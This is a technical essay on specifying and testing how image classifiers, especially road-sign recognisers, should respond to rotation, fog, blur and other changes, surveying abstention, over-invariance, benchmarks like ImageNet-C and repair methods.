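In much of Europe, a white arrow on a blue disc means "turn right" if it points right and "keep right" if it points diagonally down to the right. Rolling the camera so that the picture turns 45 degrees clockwise converts the first sign into the second. A stop sign rolled by 45 degrees is still obviously a stop sign. Blur behaves similarly, since a blur that merges the strokes of a 3 and an 8 leaves the stop sign's octagon easy to see. One range for all classes will therefore be too wide for the arrows or needlessly narrow for the stop sign, and the natural remedy is to give each class $c$ its own range $\Theta_c$:

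$$N(T(x,\theta)) = N(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta_{f(x)}.$$

The ranges for different classes have to be chosen together. If "turn right" allows clockwise rolls of up to $U_1$ and "keep right" allows anticlockwise rolls of up to $U_2$, then $U_1+U_2$ has to stay below 45 degrees. Otherwise, some picture will belong to both image sets and need two labels.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found the same interaction in training. Most ImageNet classifiers train on random crops, which may keep as little as 8% of a picture and enlarge it to full size. This raises average accuracy, but earlier studies had found that it lowered accuracy on some classes by up to 20%. One reason is that a tight crop of a car can show little besides a wheel. Labeling such crops "car" trains the network to classify wheels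 as cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" drops. Earlier researchers had tried turning cropping off for the classes that lost accuracy, which didn't work. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted cropping for the classes that the network wrongly predicted in their place (car, in this example), and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

Some of the apparent damage came from the labelling. Eighty-three classes lost more than 4% accuracy under the original labels, but only 37 did when any plausible label counted as correct.

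The safe range varies even within a class. A handwritten 1 that already leans can be rotated less further than an upright one before it looks like a slash. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) lets the range depend on a prototype, a standardised version of each image, and *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) trains a module that outputs a range for each image. These ranges are learned from the training data, so they describe how images in that data vary and can't serve as an independent check on a network trained on the same data.

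Class-specific ranges also require the true class $f(x)$. An engineer testing on labelled photographs has it, but a car on the road has only the network's prediction $N(x)$. If the network mistakes an arrow for a stop sign, the car will apply the stop sign's wide range to the arrow.

### The argument from repeated steps

Small steps don't avoid the problem. As the discussion of rotations mentioned, a classifier that has to keep its label under a 1-degree rotation of *every* image must give a 6 and a 9 the same label. With $x$ for the 6 and $R$ for the rotation, the chain is

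$$N(x)=N(Rx)=N(R^2x)=\dots=N(R^{180}x).$$

Reducing the step to a hundredth of a degree only lengthens it to 18,000 links.

Having the same label is a transitive relation, so if every image must share a label with its neighbours, the images at the two ends of a chain of neighbours must also share one. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) gives the general form, in which a group of transformations sorts all images into orbits, each consisting of everything reachable from one image. A classifier that must ignore a single small step at every image must therefore ignore any change that repeating the step can produce. Norm balls have no group structure, but requiring a constant label within a norm ball around every image has the same effect. No two images differ by more than 255 levels at any pixel, so 32 steps of at most 8 levels lead from any stop sign to any speed limit sign,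 and the classifier would have to give both the same label.

One fix is to limit the total change from the original image, as Huang and colleagues do by stopping their ladders of manipulations at the edge of a region. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees help with most image classification tasks, but that large rotations are unsafe for digits.

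The repair works only if the signs are upright in the original images. Suppose a "turn right" sign is already tilted 15 degrees in its photograph because the post is bent. Rotating the image a further 10 degrees brings the arrow to 25 degrees, past the midpoint between "turn right" and "keep right". Originals that someone already rotated to enlarge the test set cause the same problem. The engineer should therefore measure the limit from the sign's upright position, which requires recording the tilt in each original.

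### Letting the classifier abstain

The other repair keeps the demand on every image but gives the classifier a way out. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output $\bot$, which means that the network declines to answer. Two outputs are compatible, written $c_1\overset{\bot}{=}c_2$, if they are equal or if at least one of them is $\bot$. A network $F$ is $\varepsilon$-globally robust if

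$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1)\overset{\bot}{=}F(x_2)\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Compatibility isn't transitive. "6" is compatible with $\bot$, and $\bot$ with "9", but "6" is not compatible with "9". The classifier can therefore change its answer from "6" to "9" over a series of small rotations by abstaining somewhere around 90 degrees, where the digit lies on its side and people hesitate too. The range of angles where it abstains only needs to be slightly wider than one rotation step.

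To build such a network, Leino and colleagues compute for each class $i$ a number $K_i$, an upper bound on how fast the class's score can change per unit of distance in the image. If class $j$ has the highest score, the score for abstaining is

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\{\,y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This assumes the worst case, in which the winning score falls and its rival's score rises as fast as they can. Suppose "stop" scores 9 and the runner-up, "speed limit 30", scores 5, with both $K$s at 1.5. For $\varepsilon=1$, $y_\bot=5+3=8$, which is below 9, so the network predicts "stop". For $\varepsilon=1.5$, $y_\bot=5+4.5=9.5$, which is above 9, so the network abstains. Whenever the network predicts a class, that prediction provably holds throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and running the construction with $\varepsilon/2$ makes the network $\varepsilon$-globally robust.

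A network that always abstains also meets the definition, so an evaluation has to count how often a network answers correctly. On MNIST digits, with an $L_2$ radius of 1.58, one network that can abstain gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of the test images. Such a network has to learn wide margins in training. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that the definition is therefore no use for checking an existing classifier that never learned to abstain (return $\bot$).

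A classifier doesn't need a margin between every pair of classes. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the user specify which sets of labels the network must separate by a margin and which can border each other directly. A carmaker could require a margin between "stop" and every speed limit, but not between two parking signs.

A more serious limitation is that the band of abstention follows the network's own boundary. If a network has learned to classify a 9 as a 6, the 9 may lie far from any boundary, inside the network's region for "6", and the network will misclassify it without abstaining.

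### Networks that ignore what matters

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much a network can ignore. They built an invertible classifier, one whose output determines the input picture exactly. Part of the output, $z_s$, holds one score per class and decides the label, while the rest, $z_n$, does not affect it. They combined $z_s$ from one picture with $z_n$ from another and ran the network backwards to get the corresponding picture.

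The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Almost any picture could therefore be given almost any label. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 found similar pictures whose scores matched approximately.

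Their explanation is that normal training rewards a network for finding enough evidence to get the labels right, but not for using the rest. To test this, they added a shortcut to the MNIST digits. In training, a single pixel at the left border indicated the class by its position. An ordinary network made no errors on the training pictures, but when they removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong. When they instead gave each digit its own background texture and shuffled the textures at test time, the error rate was 87.8%. For a sign classifier, the shortcut could be a kind of post or wall that happened to be behind most of the 30 signs in the training set.

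They also proposed a remedy, in which a second classifier learns to predict the class from $z_n$ and the main network learns to keep class information out of $z_n$. They report that this cut the errors by up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares two different architectures. For the same invertible network, the error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% with the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with the textures.

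### When a proof protects the wrong answer

These pictures could differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether over-invariance also occurs inside the norm balls for which researchers certify robustness. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the ball allowed. One version could change any pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and another could change only a few pixels, but by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

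Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
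| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

When people had relabelled a digit after changes to a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time, while five networks trained or designed for robustness agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. For digits relabelled after changes of up to 0.4, the undefended network agreed 51% of the time and one of the robust designs agreed 8% of the time.

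They also tested a network with a mathematical proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or more under any changes of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96 of the program's 100 digits, so it can have matched people's new label on at most four, although at least 70% of people had agreed on a new label for 37. It agreed with people 63% of the time overall, and 12% of the time on the handmade digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label will not change, and for most of the handmade digits the label should have changed.

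This problem does not show up on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. Features that mean little to people, such as the number of bright pixels, therefore predict the label well, and they survive large changes to the image. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained for large radii still agreed less often than the undefended network.

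In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train networks to recognize changes that alter the correct answer. Their ordinary network agreed with people on 80.0% of the altered digits. Training it against small harmful changes reduced this to 57.9%. Adding altered digits with their new human labels to the same training rounds raised agreement to 71.0%, but accuracy under the small harmful changes was 79.0%, compared with 88.9% without the altered digits. Training on the two kinds of changed image one after the other worked less well. When the ordinary network was trained on altered digits labeled by the program that made them, instead of by people, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

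Over-invariance appears to persist at the radii people use for photographs, which are much smaller than 0.4. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. A standard suite of attacks fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures. Judging by labels from three people and GPT-4, 727 of those pictures no longer showed their original class. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network. Leaving out the 727 raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The count is rough because all three people belonged to the research team.

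Robust training isn't always harmful in this respect. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues, who made pictures that produce the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer. Pictures matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Robust training helped more than anything else tried, but it did not close the gap between people and the network. Robust training can have both effects, as Tramèr and colleagues explain about similar findings, because a network can keep more of the picture in its inner layers and still give the same final label within the radius it trained on.

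### A sign hidden by fog

When fog is dense enough, a picture of a stop sign no longer shows which sign it is. Two standards of correctness then give different answers. The sign's true class is still "stop", but the human labelling function, which judges the picture, returns $\bot$. Dirt can have the same effect. If mud closes the gaps in the 3 on a 30 sign, people read 80, and a network that still answers 30 disagrees with them but matches the sign's true class.

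The carmaker can require the true label somewhat past the human limit, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, lettering and background differed by 170 levels in clear air. The fog formula puts this difference below one level when the distance to the sign is about 1.7 times the visibility. A stop sign and a speed limit sign of the same brightness then produce practically the same grey rectangle, so no network can label both correctly. Training on such pictures teaches the network to answer with whichever sign is most common. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes a less strict scheme that lowers the confidence required of the network as the change grows, based partly on human vision data.

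Requiring abstention is closer to what a careful driver does. The specification can have three zones, here in terms of the share of contrast $t$ that survives the fog:

$$N(T(x,t))\in\begin{cases}\{\text{stop}\} & t\ge 0.41\\ \{\text{stop},\bot\} & 0.05\le t<0.41\\ \{\bot\} & t<0.05.\end{cases}$$

The first zone rules out a network that always abstains. The middle zone avoids a sharp line where people disagree, but still rules out the answer "speed limit 30". The two limits are illustrative, and measured human thresholds would be better. The margin of Leino and colleagues won't produce this behaviour by itself, because a grey rectangle may lie far from the network's boundaries. The network also needs foggy training pictures labelled $\bot$, and the car needs a sensible response to that answer.

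The last option is for the car to declare that it has left its operational design domain, slow down and hand over to the driver. This is too blunt to replace abstention. At a visibility of 100 metres, which the domain allows, every sign more than 100 metres away is practically invisible, and the car can wait until it gets closer. Abstention alone isn't enough, however, because when fog hides a sign completely, the detector finds nothing to crop and the classifier never runs, so it can't abstain. The car needs a separate measurement of visibility to detect that it may be passing signs it hasn't seen.

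### The circularity objection

One could object that the project is circular. Specifying exactly which changes preserve the label requires knowing the correct label of every changed image, and a program that could produce those labels would already be the classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that writing down an *aligned* distance between images is at least as hard as classifying them. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled photograph of each of the 43 German signs, a classifier could label any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest photograph. Complete lists of manipulations have the same problem. If the permitted changes to one stop-sign photograph produced all pictures of stop signs and nothing else, checking whether a picture could be produced this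 way would amount to recognising stop signs.

The objection holds against a complete specification, but finding errors doesn't require one. The statement "up to 10 degrees of yaw doesn't change what a sign says" covers a tiny part of $f$, and an engineer can know it without being able to define a stop sign. If $f$ is constant on a set of images and the network gives two of them different labels, at least one of those labels is wrong, even if we don't know the correct one. A partial specification can't show that a network is correct, but every violation of it involves a real error, provided that the correct label really is constant.

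People can check on a sample whether a change preserves the correct answer. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, did this for its own list of supposedly harmless changes. Three annotators looked at 200 altered examples of each kind. *INFACT* reports the share of questions that still had an answer and, among those, the share whose answer was unchanged. These shares were at least 98.5% and 99.5% for single changes, and 94.0% and 94.5% for misleading captions. Measuring both distinguishes changes that remove the evidence from changes that alter the correct class. A sample of 200 can't rule out rare exceptions, because even if it contains none, the true rate could be about 1.5%.

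A second partial list can cover changes after which the label *must* change. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, use such a list for models that read charts. A model that misreads every chart in the same way passes any test of invariance, so they edit the data behind the chart, which changes the correct answer by an amount they can calculate, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Two well-chosen edits can expose any error that rescales or shifts the values. If the model mixes up the chart's labels, no set of edits that each swap two labels can catch every mistake.

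*Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) creates training pictures by replacing the road sign in a street photograph with one of another class. An engineer could use the same edit as a test, replacing a 30 speed-limit sign with an 80 and requiring the label to change to 80. The constant classifier, which satisfies every invariance requirement, would fail this test, and so would a network that has learned to recognise the wall behind the sign.

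## Testing a classifier against the listed changes, and repairing failures

Once every change on the list has an operator and a tolerated range, an engineer can run the classifier on changed photographs and look for wrong labels. A range such as 0 to 10 degrees of yaw contains infinitely many values, so the engineer has to choose which ones to test. That choice determines what the engineer can conclude if the test finds no errors.

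### Random draws, grids and searches

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 yaw angles at random from that range, applies each to one photograph of a stop sign, and gets "stop" every time. If a share $p$ of the angles caused an error, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent draws would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.001. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the angles cause an error. For $n$ draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million draws.

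The test gives hardly any information about the worst angle. A classifier that misreads the sign at every yaw between 3.70 and 3.71 degrees fails on 0.1% of the range and would pass this test about one time in twenty.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the draws came from. If the engineer draws visibility evenly between 100 metres and 10 kilometres, about 30 of the 3,000 draws will be below 200 metres. Even if the classifier passes all 30, its failure rate in that fog could still be almost 10%. If all the draws use one photograph, the result covers only that photograph. A claim about signs in general needs a new photograph for each draw, much as Hu and colleagues drew fresh batches of pictures to check ResNet-50. Three thousand frames from a single drive don't meet this requirement, because neighbouring frames show the same sign.

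A grid of evenly spaced values is repeatable and includes the ends of the range, which random draws almost never hit exactly. But the grid grows quickly when changes are combined, and eight changes at ten strengths each give $10^8$ combinations. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran the ImageNet classifier VGG-19 on a laptop with a graphics card at 5.9 milliseconds per image. At that speed, the full grid takes nearly a week for one photograph. Testing the changes two at a time needs only 2,800 images, or about 17 seconds, but misses any failure that requires three changes at once. A grid also skips the values between its points, and the ends of a range aren't always the hardest part. The steering networks' calculated errors, for example, peaked at intermediate fog strengths.

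A search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It may follow the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameter brings the network closest to an error, or try more values near the worst one found. This is the best way to find failures. Dong and colleagues' search for bad viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every object, while random viewpoints fooled it about half the time. But because the search picks parameters that seem likely to cause errors, the share that fail doesn't estimate how often a car would encounter a failure. Its draws also aren't independent, so even a search that finds no failures can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An engineer who wants both a failure rate and a worst case has to run a separate test for each.

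### Checking every distinct image

VeriVis, a program by Pei and colleagues, tests a classifier without leaving gaps between parameter values, at least for simple changes. This is possible because a digital image holds only whole-number pixel values at whole-number positions, so many nearby parameter values produce exactly the same image. VeriVis lists the distinct images and runs the classifier on each one.

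When an image rotates about its centre, each pixel travels along a circle, and the program rounds its position to the nearest whole pixel. The rotated image changes only when a pixel crosses a line halfway between two positions. The crossing angles divide the range into intervals, and testing one angle from each interval covers the whole range. A pixel in a 224-by-224 image crosses about eight such lines on average between −2 and 2 degrees, which makes about 390,000 crossings for all 50,176 pixels. Four pixels a quarter turn apart always cross at the same angle, so about 98,000 different angles remain. Pei and colleagues count at most 95,496.

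VeriVis handles twelve changes: smoothing by the average or the median of neighbouring pixels, erosion and dilation (which replace each pixel with its darkest or brightest neighbour), contrast, brightness, a patch that covers part of the picture, rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection. For each photograph, it must check three reflections, 200 brightness levels in the tested range, and up to 250,000 shears, even though the shear range was only −0.01 to 0.01. A complete check of VGG-19 took between 1 second and 31 minutes per photograph.

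The tests covered six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer cars, and commercial image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. For the ImageNet classifiers, a violation was any changed image whose label differed from the original's, so the test was of prediction preservation. Every system had violations. On ten photographs, VGG-16 changed its label at an average of 39 of the 200 brightness levels.

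MobileNet, a small classifier, was tested on 100,000 photographs with the four checks that take the least computation. It completely passed the median smoothing check on 28.5% of the photographs, erosion on 34.6%, dilation on 31.0% and reflection on 32.8%. Its ordinary accuracy was 70.7%, so it must have failed each check on more than half of the photographs it normally gets right, even though each check used only three or four changed versions of a photograph. Some of these failures may be reasonable, since two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down.

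Failures from brightness changes were also hard to predict, because the levels that caused errors were scattered over the range without an obvious pattern. By contrast, average smoothing on one photograph caused an error at every strength beyond a certain point, so a search could have found the limit quickly. The scatter helps explain why checking every brightness level found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. One violation is enough to refute the requirement, so this ratio overstates the practical advantage of checking every level. But a search that misses most of the bad levels could easily miss all of them on a photograph that has only a few.

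This complete check is a proof for that photograph, and it works even for a commercial service whose network outsiders cannot inspect. Its main weakness is the rounding. The yaw operator described earlier blends neighbouring pixels, as most image software does, so each pixel passes through many intermediate values as the angle grows, and the number of distinct images is much larger, though still finite. VeriVis therefore checks every image that a slightly crude operator can make, and these differ slightly from the images a camera would take. Combining changes multiplies the counts, so nine strengths of smoothing, 200 brightness levels and 400 shifts make 720,000 images.

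### ImageNet-C and its score

Most researchers don't test a classifier against a list drawn up for one application. They use a common benchmark, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard one, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures:

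- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of corruption has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the whole set. Training on these corruptions is not allowed, because the aim is to measure how well the networks handle changes they weren't trained on.

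Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On clean pictures its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as high, so it had improved much less on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. A second version of the score subtracts the clean error from both sums, to measure how much a network loses to the corruption. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress between the two networks.

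For a carmaker, mCE averages over too much. ResNet-50's 76.7% includes both 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass, and frosted glass counts as much as fog. The severities have no physical unit, so severity 3 fog doesn't correspond to any number of metres of visibility, and nobody has established that people can still name the object at the highest severities. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark also has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

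A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, does include small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames and, for these movements, measures how often the label differs between neighbouring frames. This suits a car, which sees signs in sequence, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier keeps the original label. If the label changes once, halfway through 31 frames, this counts as only one change in 30 steps, although about half the frames have a different label from the original.

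### Where newer models stand

Photographs from the web contain plenty of blur, noise and compression, so ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on them with unfamiliar changes. Li and colleagues therefore invented new distortions, on which the best networks equalled or beat people. Prior exposure to a distortion matters less for a car than for research, because a carmaker doesn't mind if the classifier was trained on images of fog.

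Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, don't have an equally established test. According to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), their robustness has been studied less systematically than that of classifiers and does not depend simply on model size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark with 14 corruptions found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. Models therefore need to be tested even if they are larger or score best on clean pictures.

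Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers became right in an unstable way, not because the models had become better at seeing. Meanwhile, the probabilities that the models gave to the options became less reliable. A model can also keep its answer while its support for that answer weakens, which a test of labels won't detect until the corruption gets a little stronger. Sui and colleagues therefore track right and wrong answers separately and follow each from one severity to the next. They chose pictures whose answers respond to corruption, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary pictures.

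### Computed conditions and real ones

All the corruptions in ImageNet-C are computed, and the evidence that scores on computed conditions carry over to real ones is weak. The comparisons described earlier suggest that computed conditions can be too strict a test or too lenient. On the strict side, Ghalan and colleagues' steering network reacted more strongly to fog from a formula than to fog from a simulator. On the lenient side, Dünkel and colleagues' classifier was more accurate on generated bad weather than on real photographs of it.

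Part of the gap may come from how the pictures were taken and processed rather than from weather. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports a finding by Ramos and colleagues that a picture's features carry traces of how a camera took and processed it, and that these traces can outweigh what the picture shows. Computed tests add their own traces. For instance, Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every ImageNet-C picture as a lightly compressed JPEG, so their "Gaussian noise" is noise followed by compression.

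A computed test that gives the wrong error rates could still help in choosing between two classifiers if it ranked them in the same order as a test in real fog would. A carmaker can check this for a few conditions by photographing signs in real fog and running both classifiers on the pictures. If a classifier makes no errors on 300 independent photographs, that is enough to put its failure rate in that fog below about 1%, by the same calculation as before. Computed images are then most useful for finding conditions where a classifier may fail, which someone can then photograph.

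### The worst rotation or shift

Benchmarks like ImageNet-C report averages. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, first released in 2017, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues looked for the worst case instead. They rotated each picture and shifted it horizontally and vertically. Because these changes have only three parameters, they could test a grid of combinations, and they counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every grid point. Following the gradient, which works well for changes to individual pixels, did not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. The scattered brightness failures in VeriVis suggest why, since a search that moves steadily in one direction can stop at a harmless value and miss harmful ones farther on.

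Michaeli and Soudry used the same kind of count for their shift-resistant network. They tested two grids of 169 wrap-around shifts each. The first used whole-pixel steps, up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the second used half-pixel steps, up to 3 pixels. The table compares an ordinary network, a version with an earlier design called adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), and their alias-free version.

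| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel-grid shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The ordinary network therefore fails on at least one whole-pixel shift on the grid for about one in seven of the pictures it gets right.

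They repeated the count with their two more realistic tests. One moved the crop window by up to 6 pixels, and the other moved the picture by multiples of a sixth of a pixel, up to one pixel. The alias-free network kept its lead, but the order of the other networks changed. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the crop window moved, yet it beat three designs meant to handle shifts better when the shifts were sub-pixel. An engineer who listed "small shifts" and tested with whichever kind of shift was easiest to program could therefore choose the wrong network.

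### Repair by training

When a test finds failures, the easiest repair is to train the network on pictures changed at random within the tolerated range. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a ResNet-50 trained on randomly rotated pictures. On CIFAR-10, it classified 94.9% of upright pictures correctly and 90.1% of pictures turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the figures were 80.2% and 74.1%. An ImageNet ResNet-50 without such training fell much further, from 73.3% to 49.0%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but training on random rotations seems to remove most of the loss, leaving about 5 or 6 points.

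The repair takes little extra computation. Its main drawback is that it is specific to the changes used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one type of blur did not help enough with others, while training on several slightly reduced performance. Some classes can also lose accuracy, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with random crops. If the range of a change used in training extends past the point where the correct answer changes, the training will make the network over-invariant.

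A stronger method tries several parameter values for each picture at every training step, then trains on the one the network handles worst. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts per picture and reported much better worst-case accuracy than with ordinary random training. The ten trials add ten runs of the network to each update. If an update normally takes about as much computation as three runs, it now takes as much as 13, so training takes over four times as long.

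Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on the failures that VeriVis had found for smoothing, brightness and translation. The number of violations on ten test photographs fell by up to 60.2%, and by up to 60% when the training failures came from other photographs. The experiment counted only violations, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tries to change which parts of a picture the network relies on. Its program hides and reveals parts of a picture to find the few regions that are enough for the network's answer. It then flips or rotates the picture and trains the network to rely on the same regions in their new positions. This might help with a sign classifier that recognises the wall behind the sign, but only if the network relied on the sign in the original picture, because the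 regions come from the network's behaviour on that picture. Accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures rose by only 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by up to 0.30, so the repair has little net benefit unless transformed pictures are common.

### Repair by design

Michaeli and Soudry's network has resistance to shifts built in. This raises worst-case accuracy under wrap-around shifts by about 10 points, but lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points and makes training take seven times as long. Most of the extra time is spent filtering the activations so that fine detail doesn't turn into false patterns when the network shrinks them. APS takes much less time to train and has the same worst-case accuracy for whole-pixel shifts, but its accuracy is 3 points lower on the half-pixel grid.

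They also tried to get an exact guarantee by replacing the network's activation functions (the simple curved functions between its layers) with polynomials. In a smaller version of the network, this raised consistency under half-pixel shifts from 98.4% to 99.6% but reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Few engineers would accept that trade-off, especially since the guarantee covers only wrap-around shifts.

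Building a symmetry into a classifier requires a group of operations, such as shifts or rotations, whose effect on the activations the designer can work out in advance. Fog and dirt destroy information and have no inverse, so this repair doesn't work for them.

### Returning the picture to a typical view

Singhal and colleagues leave the classifier alone and change the picture before it gets there. Their method, FoCAL, makes several transformed versions of the incoming picture, scores how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical to the classifier. If $E$ is low for typical pictures, the label is

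$$N(t^*(x)), \qquad t^* = \arg\min_{t} E(t(x)).$$

The score has two parts, both computed with models trained on large collections of web photographs, most of which are upright and well lit. The first part uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. This part is low when one class name fits the picture much better than the average class name does. The second part measures how well Stable Diffusion predicts noise added to the picture, which it does better for pictures like those it was trained on.

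If the eight candidates are rotations of the incoming picture in steps of 45 degrees, turning that picture by 90 degrees only reorders them. The same one wins, so the label cannot change, except through corners lost in cropping. If the picture is turned by 20 degrees, all eight candidates are new and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee holds, the winning candidate may not be upright, and the classifier may not label it correctly.

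Their ImageNet results show the drawback. "Perfect uprighting" is an ideal method that uses the true angle and loses only the corners that rotation cuts off.

| Classifier | Method | Upright pictures | Randomly turned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 73.3% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 | FoCAL | 64.4% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Perfect uprighting | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| CLIP | None | 77.1% | 67.0% |
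| CLIP | FoCAL | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| CLIP | Perfect uprighting | 77.1% | 75.3% |

With FoCAL, ResNet-50 gains 13.4 points on rotated pictures but loses 8.9 on upright ones, because FoCAL sometimes rotates a picture that was already upright. It therefore improves overall results only if at least 40% of pictures arrive rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. Pictures of round parts on a factory belt easily meet this condition, but pictures of road signs taken from a car almost never do. Singhal and colleagues suggest applying FoCAL only when necessary, and in a preliminary test they could tell upright pictures from rotated ones 95% of the time.

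To handle changes of viewpoint, a generative model builds a 3D version of the object from a single picture and renders it from 60 directions for digital objects or 12 for objects in real videos. Choosing the most typical view raised accuracy on the real videos from 5.7% to 49.5%. But the test used only frames in which the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 30%, and almost any change to such a frame is likely to help. Rotating the frames by a random angle raised accuracy to 38.8%, and always rendering the 3D version from one fixed direction raised it to 45.9%, so choosing the most typical view added 3.6 points. CLIP gained an average of 9.9 points for shifts in colour and 4.1 for shifts in contrast.

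The method is slow. Choosing among eight rotations takes eight times the computation of running the classifier once. In unoptimised code, this takes 0.47 seconds per picture, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 14 metres. Correcting the colour takes 5.2 seconds. Correcting the viewpoint with 60 directions takes 13.3 seconds, during which the car travels 400 metres and passes the sign before it is classified.

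The most typical view of a road sign can be the wrong one. If "turn right" is more common in web photographs than "keep right", FoCAL may rotate an upright "keep right" arrow by 45 degrees, and the classifier will then mislabel it with high confidence. Limiting the candidates to the few degrees of roll that the camera mount allows would prevent this, but those rotations don't form a group, so FoCAL could no longer guarantee that a rotated image gets the same label.

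## Proving that a decision holds over a whole range of change

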